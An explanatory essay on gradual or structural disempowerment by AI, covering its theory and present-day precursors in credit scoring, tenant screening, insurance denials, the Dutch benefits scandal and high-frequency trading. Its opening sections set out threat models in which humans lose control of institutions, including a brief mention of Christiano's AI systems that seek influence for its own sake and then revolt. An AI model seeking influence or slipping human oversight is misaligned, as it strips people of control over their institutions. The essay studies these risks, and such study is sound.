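# Present-Day Precursors of Structural Disempowerment

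## What structural disempowerment means and what would count as an early sign

Structural disempowerment is the loss of human influence over large social systems, such as the economy, culture and the state, through incentives and dependence rather than a seizure of power. Some researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence think this could happen to humanity as a whole. They see an early form of it in software that already sets pay, scores borrowers, screens job applicants and picks what people read.

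Alejandro G., a rideshare driver in Houston, works under software of this kind. He told Human Rights Watch for *The Gig Trap* (2025) that he made "really good money" at first. From June 2021, rides became scarce and his share of the fares shrank. Some hours brought in $20 and others $2. He fell behind on his rent and car payments and sold his computer to a pawn shop. The platform's software determines which ride requests reach a driver like him and what each one pays, and it may also suspend his account. The route probably comes from a navigation app. If he looks at social media between rides, software called a recommender system chooses and orders the posts he sees. Late car payments can lower the credit score that the next lender's software will check.

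Drivers have no say in the pay formula, but they have some leverage because the platform earns very little without them. The larger worry is what happens to people in general if machines take over so much of the work, and so many of the decisions, that companies and governments no longer need people the way the platform needs drivers.

In October 2026, CBS News introduced its readers to "gradual disempowerment", the name researchers had given this worry the year before, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026). A month later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, publicly rejected the suggestion that people should surrender their free will to AI systems. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) saw two questions in that dispute, whether machines should govern people and whether people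 should let machines do more of their work and make more of their decisions. The structural worry is that if people hand over enough work and decisions, machines could end up governing them without anybody having chosen it.

Structural disempowerment concerns people's influence over institutions, which could weaken even if people think as sharply as ever. Press coverage often confuses it with personal over-reliance on AI. Landymore (2026), in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, illustrated the idea with students who let a chatbot do their homework, which may well leave them worse off but is a different problem.

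### From easy measurement to gradual disempowerment

The word "structural" goes back to a February 2019 article, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019). Analysts at the time mostly sorted the dangers of AI into accidents, where a system fails, and misuse, where someone uses it to do harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a category for the ways a technology changes the situation in which everyone acts, for instance by opening a gap between private gain and public harm or making a competition look winner-take-all. They had in mind nuclear deterrence and cyber conflict, where AI could be destabilising without malfunctioning or being misused. The category also fits a pay formula, which can work exactly as its designers intended, at a law-abiding company, and still leave a whole occupation with less control over its working life.

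A month later, *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, described what a slow catastrophe of this type might look like. It starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and those that are hard to measure. Persuading someone to vote for a candidate is easy to measure, because a campaign can try many messages, count the results and keep what works. Helping that person find out whether the candidate would bring about the society they want is hard to measure, because no quick count shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crimes versus preventing crime, and increasing one's wealth on paper versus increasing one's actual control over resources.

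Institutions already tend to pursue what they can measure. On Christiano's account, machine learning strengthens this tendency because it makes trial and error enormously more powerful but does much less for goals that require understanding. Each machine learning system has an objective, a quantity its makers want it to raise or lower, which is normally a proxy for something they care about. When the proxy is pursued hard enough, improving it no longer serves the original goal. Companies that pursue profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and a police force that pursues a low number of complaints learns to suppress them. For a while people notice these problems, choose better measures and forbid the worst abuses. Eventually these corrections become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people delegate them to systems that also have measurable objectives.

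Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". The structural literature takes from his essay the expectation that nobody will be sure anything is wrong. Christiano thought people really would get richer for some time, and that the forces taking control away from them would at first look much like corporate lobbying. The literature takes less from the essay's second half, which describes systems that come to seek influence for its own sake and then fail or revolt suddenly.

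In his essay, Christiano explains how powerful systems could drift from what people want, but he says less about why that drift has stayed within bounds until now. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud addressed that question in January 2025, in the paper that coined "gradual disempowerment". A later version appeared as Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025), *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

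According to Kulveit and colleagues, today's economies, states and cultures mostly produce things that people want, though nothing guarantees it. People keep these systems in line partly through explicit influence, which means steering them on purpose with votes, purchases and strikes. People also have implicit influence because the systems run on human labour and thought. Whoever is in charge therefore has to keep people alive, reasonably capable and reasonably willing, even when nobody is trying to exert influence. For example, a government that relies on income tax has a reason to care whether its citizens have jobs. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of implicit influence is hard to see because no one has ever lived in a society without it.

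If machines become cheaper or better than people at most of what these systems need, people's implicit influence shrinks because the systems can do without them. Their explicit influence shrinks too. A strike by replaceable workers costs the employer little, and a household without wages has little influence through what it buys. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a state that raises its money from taxes on AI profits and so has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. Where an institution already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did, which is another instance of Christiano's point.

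People may struggle to use one system to protect themselves from another, such as using the state to defend wages, because companies that gain from replacing workers can spend part of the gain on lobbying and shaping public opinion. The loss of influence in the economy then spreads to politics and culture. Managers and ministers who resist automation also lose ground to those who don't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if all these systems drift away from human influence together, the loss could become effectively irreversible, which they count as an existential catastrophe even if no machine attacks anyone.

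The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that AIs could disempower people without being misaligned, disobeying instructions, revolting or colluding. He largely agrees with the thesis, though he puts less weight than its authors on the link between taxation and representation, and more on people's ability to withhold their work or rebel. He also warns that "gradual" might mean only a few years. Duvenaud made the same point about obedient AIs in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, and estimated a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Others dispute the reasoning. For example, *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

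Kulveit and colleagues give baseline figures for the United States, where labour receives about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what an economy produces in a year) and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The figures overlap because much consumer spending comes out of wages. The labour share is a rough gauge of how much the economy still needs people's work, and the consumer share of how much production still responds to what people buy. Neither figure would capture most of what happens on a driver's phone. When a shopper buys whatever a recommender system lists first, the purchase still counts in full as consumer spending.

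The paper also distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people's share of economic power falls and they decide very little, though their living standards may keep rising. In the absolute case, they can no longer secure what they need, eventually perhaps not even food and shelter. Rising incomes are therefore evidence against absolute disempowerment but are compatible with the relative kind.

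### What makes something a precursor

Kulveit and colleagues estimated that people had so far delegated only a small share of economic choices to algorithms, in areas such as recommendation, trading and logistics, and they do not say that disempowerment has already happened. (To delegate a decision is to let a machine make it, or settle it in practice while a person signs it off.) The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Present-day evidence about the thesis therefore has to come from early forms of the process.

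How much a case looks like machine control is a poor guide to whether it is an early sign of structural disempowerment. A dictator who tracks dissidents with facial recognition may seem to have put people under machine control, but a person seized that power and uses the machine as a tool. A newspaper editor who rewrites headlines because a ranking algorithm sends more readers to a certain kind of headline seems to be just doing a job. Yet the editor's case contains parts of the argument above. Competition pushed the editor into it, a measurable objective that somebody else chose now shapes the work, and a paper that refuses loses readers to one that complies.

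For the thesis, a precursor is a present development that works by the same mechanism as the feared disempowerment. Dependence alone does not qualify. Most people in rich countries depend completely on the electricity grid, but they can still vote for governments that regulate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that dependence need not produce disempowerment, and that permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to regain it. Even then, officials could keep their formal authority and continue to sign the papers.

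Claims about precursors vary in how well they are supported. *Memetic Capture* (2026) holds that recommendation algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, and that newer AI acts on culture by "the same mechanisms". This is the right sort of claim, but the only support given for the part about politics and elections is a single work from 2014, when recommendation algorithms were young. *Who's in Charge* (2026) is more careful. It studies real conversations with AI assistants for signs that users come away with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that are not really their own. It connects these effects to the loss of influence over society through an explicit condition, which readers can check separately from the measurements. If teams of people and AI assistants outcompeted people working alone while producing work that fits human values less well, competition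 would spread the misfit through the economy.

### Four questions to ask of any delegation

Four questions help to tell whether a given case shares the mechanism.

1. How much do people delegate, and do they keep a real check on it?
2. Who sets the objective, and who gains?
3. Can the people affected leave, contest the decision or reverse it?
4. Does the system still need people, as workers, customers or citizens?

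A thermostat controls when the heating runs, many times a day, so in a narrow sense the delegation is total. But the householder chooses the temperature, enjoys the warmth, and can turn the dial or remove the device. Nobody's standing in the world depends on whether the thermostat needs them. The situation changes, even with the same device, if the electricity supplier gets permission to adjust the setting at hours of peak demand. The objective is then partly the supplier's, and a household that wants to opt out may have to give up a discount.

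Platforms use software to "deactivate" workers, which means suspending or dismissing them. Human Rights Watch surveyed 127 platform workers in Texas in 2023, and 40 of them had lost access to a platform at least once. The sample was not random, so the results apply only to those workers. The platform sets the rules and saves the cost of supervisors, though passengers also gain when the software removes a dangerous driver.

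The evidence on whether workers can leave or contest decisions is mixed. Platforms eventually cleared nearly half of the deactivated workers, which suggests that the software is often wrong, but these workers had still lost income in the meantime. Most of the deactivated workers told Human Rights Watch that they had received no explanation or a poor one, and appeals generally went through the app or to call-centre staff with little authority to overturn decisions. A driver can switch to a competing app, but an algorithm will probably make the decisions there too.

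The platform still needs drivers, but it hardly needs any particular driver, so drivers have implicit influence as a group and almost none individually. To use that influence, they would have to act together, and their status as independent contractors denies them the right to bargain collectively. The law therefore contributes to their weakness, which is a reason to be careful about blaming the algorithm for all of it.

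The answers cannot be added up into a single score. It is less troubling to hand over nearly everything to a device that can be unplugged than to hand over just the decision about whether a person may work, with no way to appeal it.

### Why the history matters more than the present state

The thesis describes a trend, which a survey from one year cannot show. A survey could find 40 deactivations among 127 Texan workers whether the practice was spreading, had levelled off or was declining after a lawsuit. Alejandro's story is more informative because it compares his earlier and later earnings, but one man's earnings cannot show whether the change came from the pay formula or the number of drivers on the road.

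Some of the four questions hardly make sense unless they are asked about a period of time. People learn whether they can reverse a delegation by trying. Whether influence depends on being needed becomes clear when a system starts to need fewer people and observers can see whether those who remain are listened to less. A snapshot also misleads because, as Christiano said, the process would have no agreed moment at which things went wrong, and its early stages would look like ordinary lobbying or bad management. An observer on any one date could reasonably argue that nothing unusual was happening.

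Christiano expected people to succeed at first in spotting and fixing bad measures, so a record of successful corrections fits the pessimistic account about as well as the reassuring one. How the corrections change over time is more telling. In the pattern Christiano described, each new round takes longer, costs more, or needs another layer of software. If courts, customers and regulators instead make corrections faster as they learn how a system works, that would not fit the pattern, even where delegation keeps growing.

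## Credit, insurance and tenant scores, 1989 to 2026

Lending has one of the longest records of people handing decisions to a formula, and of courts and regulators trying to correct the results. Before credit scoring, a loan officer read the application and decided. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes how lenders often set a series of hurdles, such as a maximum debt-to-income ratio. An officer might turn down an applicant who failed one hurdle without looking at the rest of the file. Two officers could also disagree about the same applicant, because each relied on their own experience.

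Statistical scoring began in the late 1950s, and lenders were slow to take an interest. In 1958 the company now called FICO offered to explain the idea to the 50 biggest American lenders, and only one replied, according to Marketplace (2014). By the end of the 1970s most of the largest banks and card issuers used scores, which they generally built from their own customers' records.

The general-purpose FICO score of 1989 drew on the files of credit-reporting agencies, which collect payment records from thousands of lenders, so a bank could now buy a score for someone it had never dealt with. All three national agencies offered the score by 1991 (FICO, 2019). By 2007 the company estimated that its scores were used in more than 10 billion credit decisions a year and in over 75% of new US mortgages.

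A shared score makes it harder to escape a bad judgment by going elsewhere. A borrower whom one loan officer disliked could try another bank, but every bank sees much the same FICO score. Job applicants face the same problem when many employers use one screening model.

### How points become a refusal

A scorecard is a table that turns facts about a person into points. In an invented example from MathWorks' *About Credit Scorecards*, a 31-year-old with an income of $52,000 gets 25 points for age and 28 for income, and other characteristics bring the total to 238.

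To set the points, a developer labels each past loan account as good or bad, where "bad" often means a payment at least 90 days late. The developer then uses logistic regression, a statistical method, to find which facts known at the start best predicted the outcome. A typical model uses eight to fifteen of these facts. FICO attributes about 35% of its score's predictive accuracy to payment history and about 30% to how much the person owes. The credit file records late payments but usually not the reasons for them.

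Developers then convert the result to a convenient scale, often by choosing how many points should double the odds of repayment. Suppose that 20 points double the odds and a score of 600 means 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. The odds at score *s* are then 30 × 2^((*s* − 600)/20), and the chance of default is 1/(1 + odds).

| Score | Odds of repayment | Chance of default | Expected defaults per 1,000 loans |
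|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30:1 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 620 | 60:1 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 640 | 120:1 | 0.8% | 8 |

Lenders don't refuse anyone based on these scores until they pick a cut-off. If 1,000 people apply at each of the three scores, a lender with a cut-off of 600 accepts all 3,000 and expects about 57 defaults. Raising the cut-off to 620 would avoid about 32 of those defaults, but the lender would refuse 1,000 people, of whom about 968 would have repaid.

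The right cut-off for the lender depends on its costs. If it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $3,000 on a default, it breaks even at odds of 30:1, so it should lend to applicants who score 600 or higher. If a default costs it $6,000, the break-even score rises to 620, even though the applicants are just as reliable. The calculation leaves out the harm to the 968 people who go without a loan.

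Real scores behave much the same way. Experian's *Constant Dollars at Risk* gives an odds chart for VantageScore 3, a rival to FICO that the three agencies created. The chart shows 33 good accounts for every bad one at scores around 700, 60 around 730 and 116 around 757, so the odds double roughly every 30 points. SAS's 2017 textbook *Intelligent Credit Scoring*, by Naeem Siddiqi, gives an example in which a cut-off of 163 accepts about 70% of applicants. About 5% of those who only just pass, with scores between 163 and 172, are likely to go bad. Applicants just below the cut-off are probably not much worse, so a lender that refuses them would expect most to repay.

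### Machine learning and thin files

Siddiqi wrote in 2017 that banks overwhelmingly chose logistic regression and similar methods because they were open, simple and easy to defend to regulators. Newer machine learning models can combine hundreds of small decision trees and can detect, for example, that a high card balance matters more for someone with a short credit history.

Lenders that use machine learning models still want a familiar score. *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores* (2025) proposes a way to convert a model's output so that a fixed number of points still roughly doubles the odds. The usual straight-line conversion does this less well. The borrower gets the same kind of number as before, but nobody can calculate it any longer by adding up a column of points.

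Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, studied who would gain if mortgage lenders switched from logistic regression to machine learning. They used both methods to predict defaults on more than nine million US mortgages issued between 2009 and 2013, then put the predictions into a simple model of a competitive mortgage market. Machine learning predicted defaults better, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit, and interest rates varied more both between and within groups.

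Fuster and colleagues found that most of the effect came from a powerful model's greater flexibility in relating ordinary facts, such as income and debt, to default. Little of it came from the model inferring a borrower's race from other data, so a ban on using race would not remove most of the gap.

Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that VantageScore 3.0 was 7% less accurate at separating people who defaulted from people who didn't for minority applicants than for others, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. They found that better algorithms can't fix this gap. They linked the anonymous credit records of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages, income and likely ethnicity. Because nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, they checked whether the person fell 90 days behind on other debts,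 such as a car loan, in the next two years.

Blattner and Nelson then trained their own models, including separate ones for each group, and the gap in precision barely changed. Differences in the credit files explained about half of it. Minority and poorer applicants more often had files with few loans, a short history, past defaults or only one type of loan. They estimate that equally precise scores for everyone would shrink the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. The problem also sustains itself, because people who can't borrow can't build the record that would make their next score more accurate.

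These studies compare real scores with better ones, but what scores historically replaced was the judgment of loan officers. The Federal Reserve examined about 300,000 credit records for its 2007 report and found that people with higher scores defaulted less often in every major demographic group. It found no evidence that the inputs were proxies for race, though some were partly proxies for age. Credit had become more available across races and ethnicities over the previous 25 years. Scoring probably helped, because it made small loans cheap to assess and let lenders compete for customers far from their branches. It probably also made decisions more consistent, leaving less room for loan officers' prejudice.

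The case that scoring widened access to credit is fairly convincing, but it rests partly on inference. The Federal Reserve acknowledged that scoring had spread too long ago to measure much of its effect directly, and it found no compelling evidence that any one group had gained markedly more than others. FICO's claim that its score "took human judgment and biases out of the system" goes well beyond this evidence. A formula that treats every file the same way can still be wrong more often about people with little credit history.

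### Tenants and patients

Landlords also buy scores on applicants. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black applicants who paid part of their rent with public housing vouchers, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent after landlords turned them down. Cohen Milstein, a law firm which represented them, says housing authorities pay an average of more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. SafeRent's score did not account for these payments, and landlords could not adjust the score. Louis says the apartment's management company told her it accepted no appeals and could not override the result.

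SafeRent argued that it couldn't be liable for discrimination because it only supplied a score and the landlord made the decision (Fortune, 2024). The US government filed a statement in the case in January 2023 (US Department of Justice, *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*). The statement sided with the tenants on this point, and the judge let the discrimination claims go ahead.

The parties settled before any ruling on whether SafeRent had discriminated. In November 2024 the court approved a payment of about $2.3 million. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for voucher holders, and landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant doesn't have a voucher, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Those restrictions should apply until late 2029.

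In health insurance, the equivalent dispute is about whether software overrules doctors. A lawsuit filed in 2023 accuses UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth of using a program called nH Predict to cut off payment for the care elderly patients receive after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide coverage.

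*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's rate of denying such claims more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing is consistent with the accusation, but other changes, such as new staff incentives, could also have caused the increase. The order, issued in March 2026, may help clarify the cause because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' judgment, what savings the company expected and how its internal AI board supervised the tool. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules.

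The case is still far from a verdict. In May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota pushed back the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the plaintiffs can sue on behalf of a class of patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth had raised one of its defences too late (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

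### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on earlier childcare benefit applications to score new ones by how likely they were to contain errors. Officials checked the applications with the highest risk scores by hand, without being told why the scores were high. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

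Most of the harm came from officials' later decisions to reclaim the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over small errors such as a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Tens of thousands of parents suffered, and many lost their homes or jobs. Child protection authorities took more than a thousand children from affected families into care.

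Besides the parents flagged by the model, fraud teams investigated whole groups of parents because they used the same childcare agency. The harsh law would have ruined people even without the model, and under a milder law a bad risk score might have meant only some paperwork for a family. But the model influenced which families were harmed, and because it used nationality, the harm fell unequally.

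Parents, their lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament spent years forcing the facts into the open. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. That December a parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for processing nationality unlawfully, and the state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. Officials were still processing claims years later.

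### When a score counts as the decision

In Europe, SafeRent's defence that somebody else makes the decision would face an obstacle in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied across the EU since 2018. The article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand that a human step in, give their side and contest the decision.

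The word "solely" seemed to leave a loophole, because a bank could have an employee approve whatever the score implied. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method only in outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the decisions.

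The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation, because the bank could not explain the calculation and the agency would not count as having decided anything. National courts must judge how heavily a lender relied on the score. A lender that refuses everyone below 620 presumably draws strongly on it, while one whose loan officers weigh the score against other evidence might not.

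A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

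With a simple scorecard, a lender could easily tell an applicant who scored 606 that a lower card balance would have added 14 points, enough to reach the approval cutoff. With a machine learning model, the effect of a lower balance may depend on everything else in the file, so the lender would have to rerun the model for that person. The EU AI Act adds further duties for credit scoring, but these rulings already apply.

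In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulators also used to look for "disparate impact", where a lending practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it.

In April 2026 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) says this guts fair lending enforcement. The change took effect on July 21, but it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the law, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final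 Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

Borrowers still have a right to the reasons for a credit decision, but those reasons can't reveal the kind of problem that Blattner and Nelson measured. A lender's letter might correctly list too few accounts as a reason, but it wouldn't show that the score is less reliable for people from the applicant's background. Finding that out requires comparing thousands of files.

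### Contesting a score

The people in these cases usually failed when they challenged decisions individually. Louis's landlord would not hear an appeal, SCHUFA would not explain its scoring in detail, and Dutch parents lost in court for years. In the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The 90% can't be taken as the error rate for all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if the figures are roughly right, an insurer could lose almost every appeal and still save money by denying claims.

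Collective or public action worked, such as a class action, a parliamentary inquiry or a ruling from Europe's highest court. None of it depended on the lender, landlord or tax office needing the person who complained. In Kulveit and colleagues' terms, these people had explicit influence, through law and politics, but almost no implicit influence. Explicit influence was slow. The Dutch withdrew their model about seven years after introducing it, and the UnitedHealth plaintiffs have spent more than two years mostly establishing what they are allowed to see. A patient who needs a nursing-home bed this week has to pay for it or go home long before a court rules on who made the decision.

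## Machines take over exchange trading, 1998 to 2026

A lender's software could take a minute to score an applicant without changing the result, but on a stock exchange a few millionths of a second can determine who gets a trade, so nobody can check the decision as it happens. Delegation in trading went furthest in the job of intermediary between buyers and sellers.

### The order book and the trading floor

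An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the prices at which people are willing to buy or sell each share. Someone who wants to pay no more than £5.00 a share sends a limit order, which waits in the book until a seller accepts that price. If several waiting orders could match a new one, the one with the best price trades first, and if prices are equal, the oldest order trades first.

Buyers and sellers rarely turn up at the same moment. Market makers fill the gap by offering both to buy and to sell, for example at £4.99 and £5.01. They earn the difference, called the spread, in return for the risk that whoever trades with them knows something they don't. On the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a person called a specialist did this job for each stock and had a duty to keep trading orderly. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades in the 1990s and early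 2000s, according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021).

US rules sped up the change. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, let electronic trading systems compete with exchanges without becoming exchanges. In 2001 share prices moved from fractions of a dollar to cents, which cut the smallest possible spread from 6.25 cents to one cent and left human market makers with much less income.

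A rule adopted in 2005 bars trading venues from filling an order at a worse price than a protected quote on another venue, as Orrick's *SEC proposes rescission of Regulation NMS trade-through and locked/crossed market rules* (2026) explains. The rule protects only quotes that a computer can accept automatically, so other venues can ignore a price that a person on a floor has to confirm. The New York Stock Exchange's share of trading in its own listed stocks fell from about 79% in January 2005 to about 25% in October 2009, according to the SEC.

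Investors gained from this. Aquilina and colleagues report that trading costs clearly fell, and that most of the decline seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Investors had therefore already received most of the savings before much of the later spending on speed.

### A race for an outdated price

High-frequency trading is automated trading in which firms send and cancel large numbers of orders within fractions of a second. Latency is the delay before a firm's response to an event reaches the exchange. In latency arbitrage, a firm profits by reacting to public information sooner than others do.

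Suppose a market maker in London is offering 1,000 shares of a fund that tracks American stocks, at £5.00 each. American stock prices jump in the Chicago futures market, and the fund's shares are now worth £5.02. Anyone who buys all 1,000 at the old price gains £20. Computers at three trading firms detect the jump and send orders to buy. The market maker's computer also detects it and sends a cancellation.

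The exchange handles these messages one at a time. One firm's order arrives before the rest and takes all 1,000 shares. The market maker's cancellation arrives seven microseconds (millionths of a second) later, and the exchange rejects it as too late. The other two orders fail because there is nothing left to buy. The winner had the same information as the others. Market makers expect losses like this one and cover them by widening their spreads, which ordinary investors pay.

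For years nobody could tell how common these races were, because public trading data show completed trades but leave out orders that fail. Aquilina and colleagues got the missing records through the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which used its legal powers to request them from the London Stock Exchange. The records contained about 2.2 billion messages, covering 43 trading days in 2015 and the shares of Britain's 350 largest listed companies. The researchers counted a race whenever at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

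The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had reached the exchange slightly after the loser's, and random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Races accounted for about 22% of trading volume in FTSE 100 stocks, or 44% under the loosest definition that Aquilina and colleagues tried. Six firms accounted for 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses. The average race was worth about £2, and roughly one in five was unprofitable when measured a second later.

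These small sums act like a tax of about half a basis point on trading, or 50p on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues think ordinary households saving for retirement needn't worry about it, but it matters to large investors. They estimate that it totals about £60 million a year in the UK and $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The London count is solid because it comes from the exchange's own records. The worldwide figure is much less certain because they assumed that races elsewhere are about as profitable, relative to trading volume, as they were in London over nine weeks in 2015.

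### Why firms keep paying for speed

Trading firms have paid for undersea cables, microwave links between financial centres, and space beside the exchanges' computers. Most of them might be better off if they all stopped paying for speed. Suppose two firms compete for £10 million a year in profits that go to the faster firm, and faster equipment costs each firm £3 million a year. If both are equally fast, they split the profits, so each makes £5 million if neither buys the equipment and £2 million if both do.

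| | Other firm stays slow | Other firm buys speed |
|---|---|---|
| **You stay slow** | You make £5 million | You make nothing |
| **You buy speed** | You make £7 million | You make £2 million |

Each firm earns more by buying speed, whatever the other does. Both therefore buy it and make £2 million each, when they could have made £5 million each if neither had bought it. Nobody chose this outcome, which results from the firms' separate decisions. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the real race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

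A market maker can't protect itself by staying out of races, because faster firms will still trade against its outdated quotes. In London, the six leading firms did about 80% of the buying and selling against outdated quotes but posted only about 42% of those quotes, and slower participants posted the rest.

Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed a remedy in 2015. An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price, instead of handling them one at a time. In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the three firms would have to outbid each other, which would push the price from £5.00 towards £5.02 and leave little profit for anyone. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs, as measured by the spread, by 17%.

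Exchanges already run auctions like this at the end of the day. The closing auction handled 6.6% of US share volume in March 2026, according to Liquidnet's *Liquidity Landscape (US edition)* (2026). The drawback of using batch auctions all day is that no new price can form between them. Aldridge reports that European regulators found 99.9% of the orders in their periodic auctions copied reference prices from elsewhere, so those auctions could hardly have worked without a continuous market.

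Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge describes research that found shares in small and medium-sized companies then became easier to trade and more accurately priced, while pricing accuracy changed little for large companies. Faster traders captured more of the gains, and individual investors in smaller stocks lost more. These results are only limited evidence against batch auctions, because Taiwan had held its auctions every five seconds, about 50 times less often than Budish and colleagues suggested.

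The speed race has the competitive pressure that the disempowerment argument relies on. A firm that won't automate further loses business to one that will, so no single firm can leave the race. But the people who set an exchange's rules can probably end it if they accept the drawbacks. Taiwan's exchange changed how its whole market matched orders, and every trading firm had to adapt.

### What people still decide

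A machine's share of trades is a poor measure of its share of investment decisions. Suppose one pension fund decides to sell a million shares and another decides to buy them. A market maker's software buys the shares in thousands of small pieces and sells them on in the same way. The software takes part in every trade and does half of all the buying and selling, but the two funds decided who would own the shares.

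An older estimate in WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* put high-frequency trading at just over half of US share volume. A more recent figure covers only one firm, the market maker Citadel Securities, which trades nearly 25% of daily US share volume, according to *Evolving Our Equities Franchise*, a letter to clients from its president (Esposito, 2025).

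In 2025, 50.6% of US share trading took place off exchanges, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review*. Dealers trading with their own money handled about four-fifths of that, or roughly 41% of all US share volume. Many of these dealers are automated market makers, but the 41% also includes banks, so it can't be used as a new estimate of high-frequency trading.

The people who trade for pension funds and other large investors have handed less of their trading to machines. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025* reports that 253 of them interviewed in North America sent nearly 40% of their orders through algorithms. These programs typically split a large order into small ones so that other traders don't notice it and move the price. About 36% of trading desks also used an "algo wheel", software that chooses which broker's algorithm gets the order. Markets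 Media's *US Equities Trading Revenues Jumped in 2025* (2026) puts the share for algorithms and automatic order routing at 43% in 2025. Even on a desk that used algorithms for every order, a portfolio manager could choose what to buy.

Automation has been slower in the US government bond market. In 2019 a Treasury official said that automated trading firms accounted for about 60% of volume on the electronic venues where they mostly traded, but only 20% of the whole market, according to Capital Markets in Africa's *Big Banks Hold Flash Boys at Bay With Grip on Treasuries Trading*. Much of the rest was banks dealing directly with customers, particularly in older bonds. Automated firms may have a larger share today, but in 2019 banks still had much of the business, long after computers had taken over stock exchanges.

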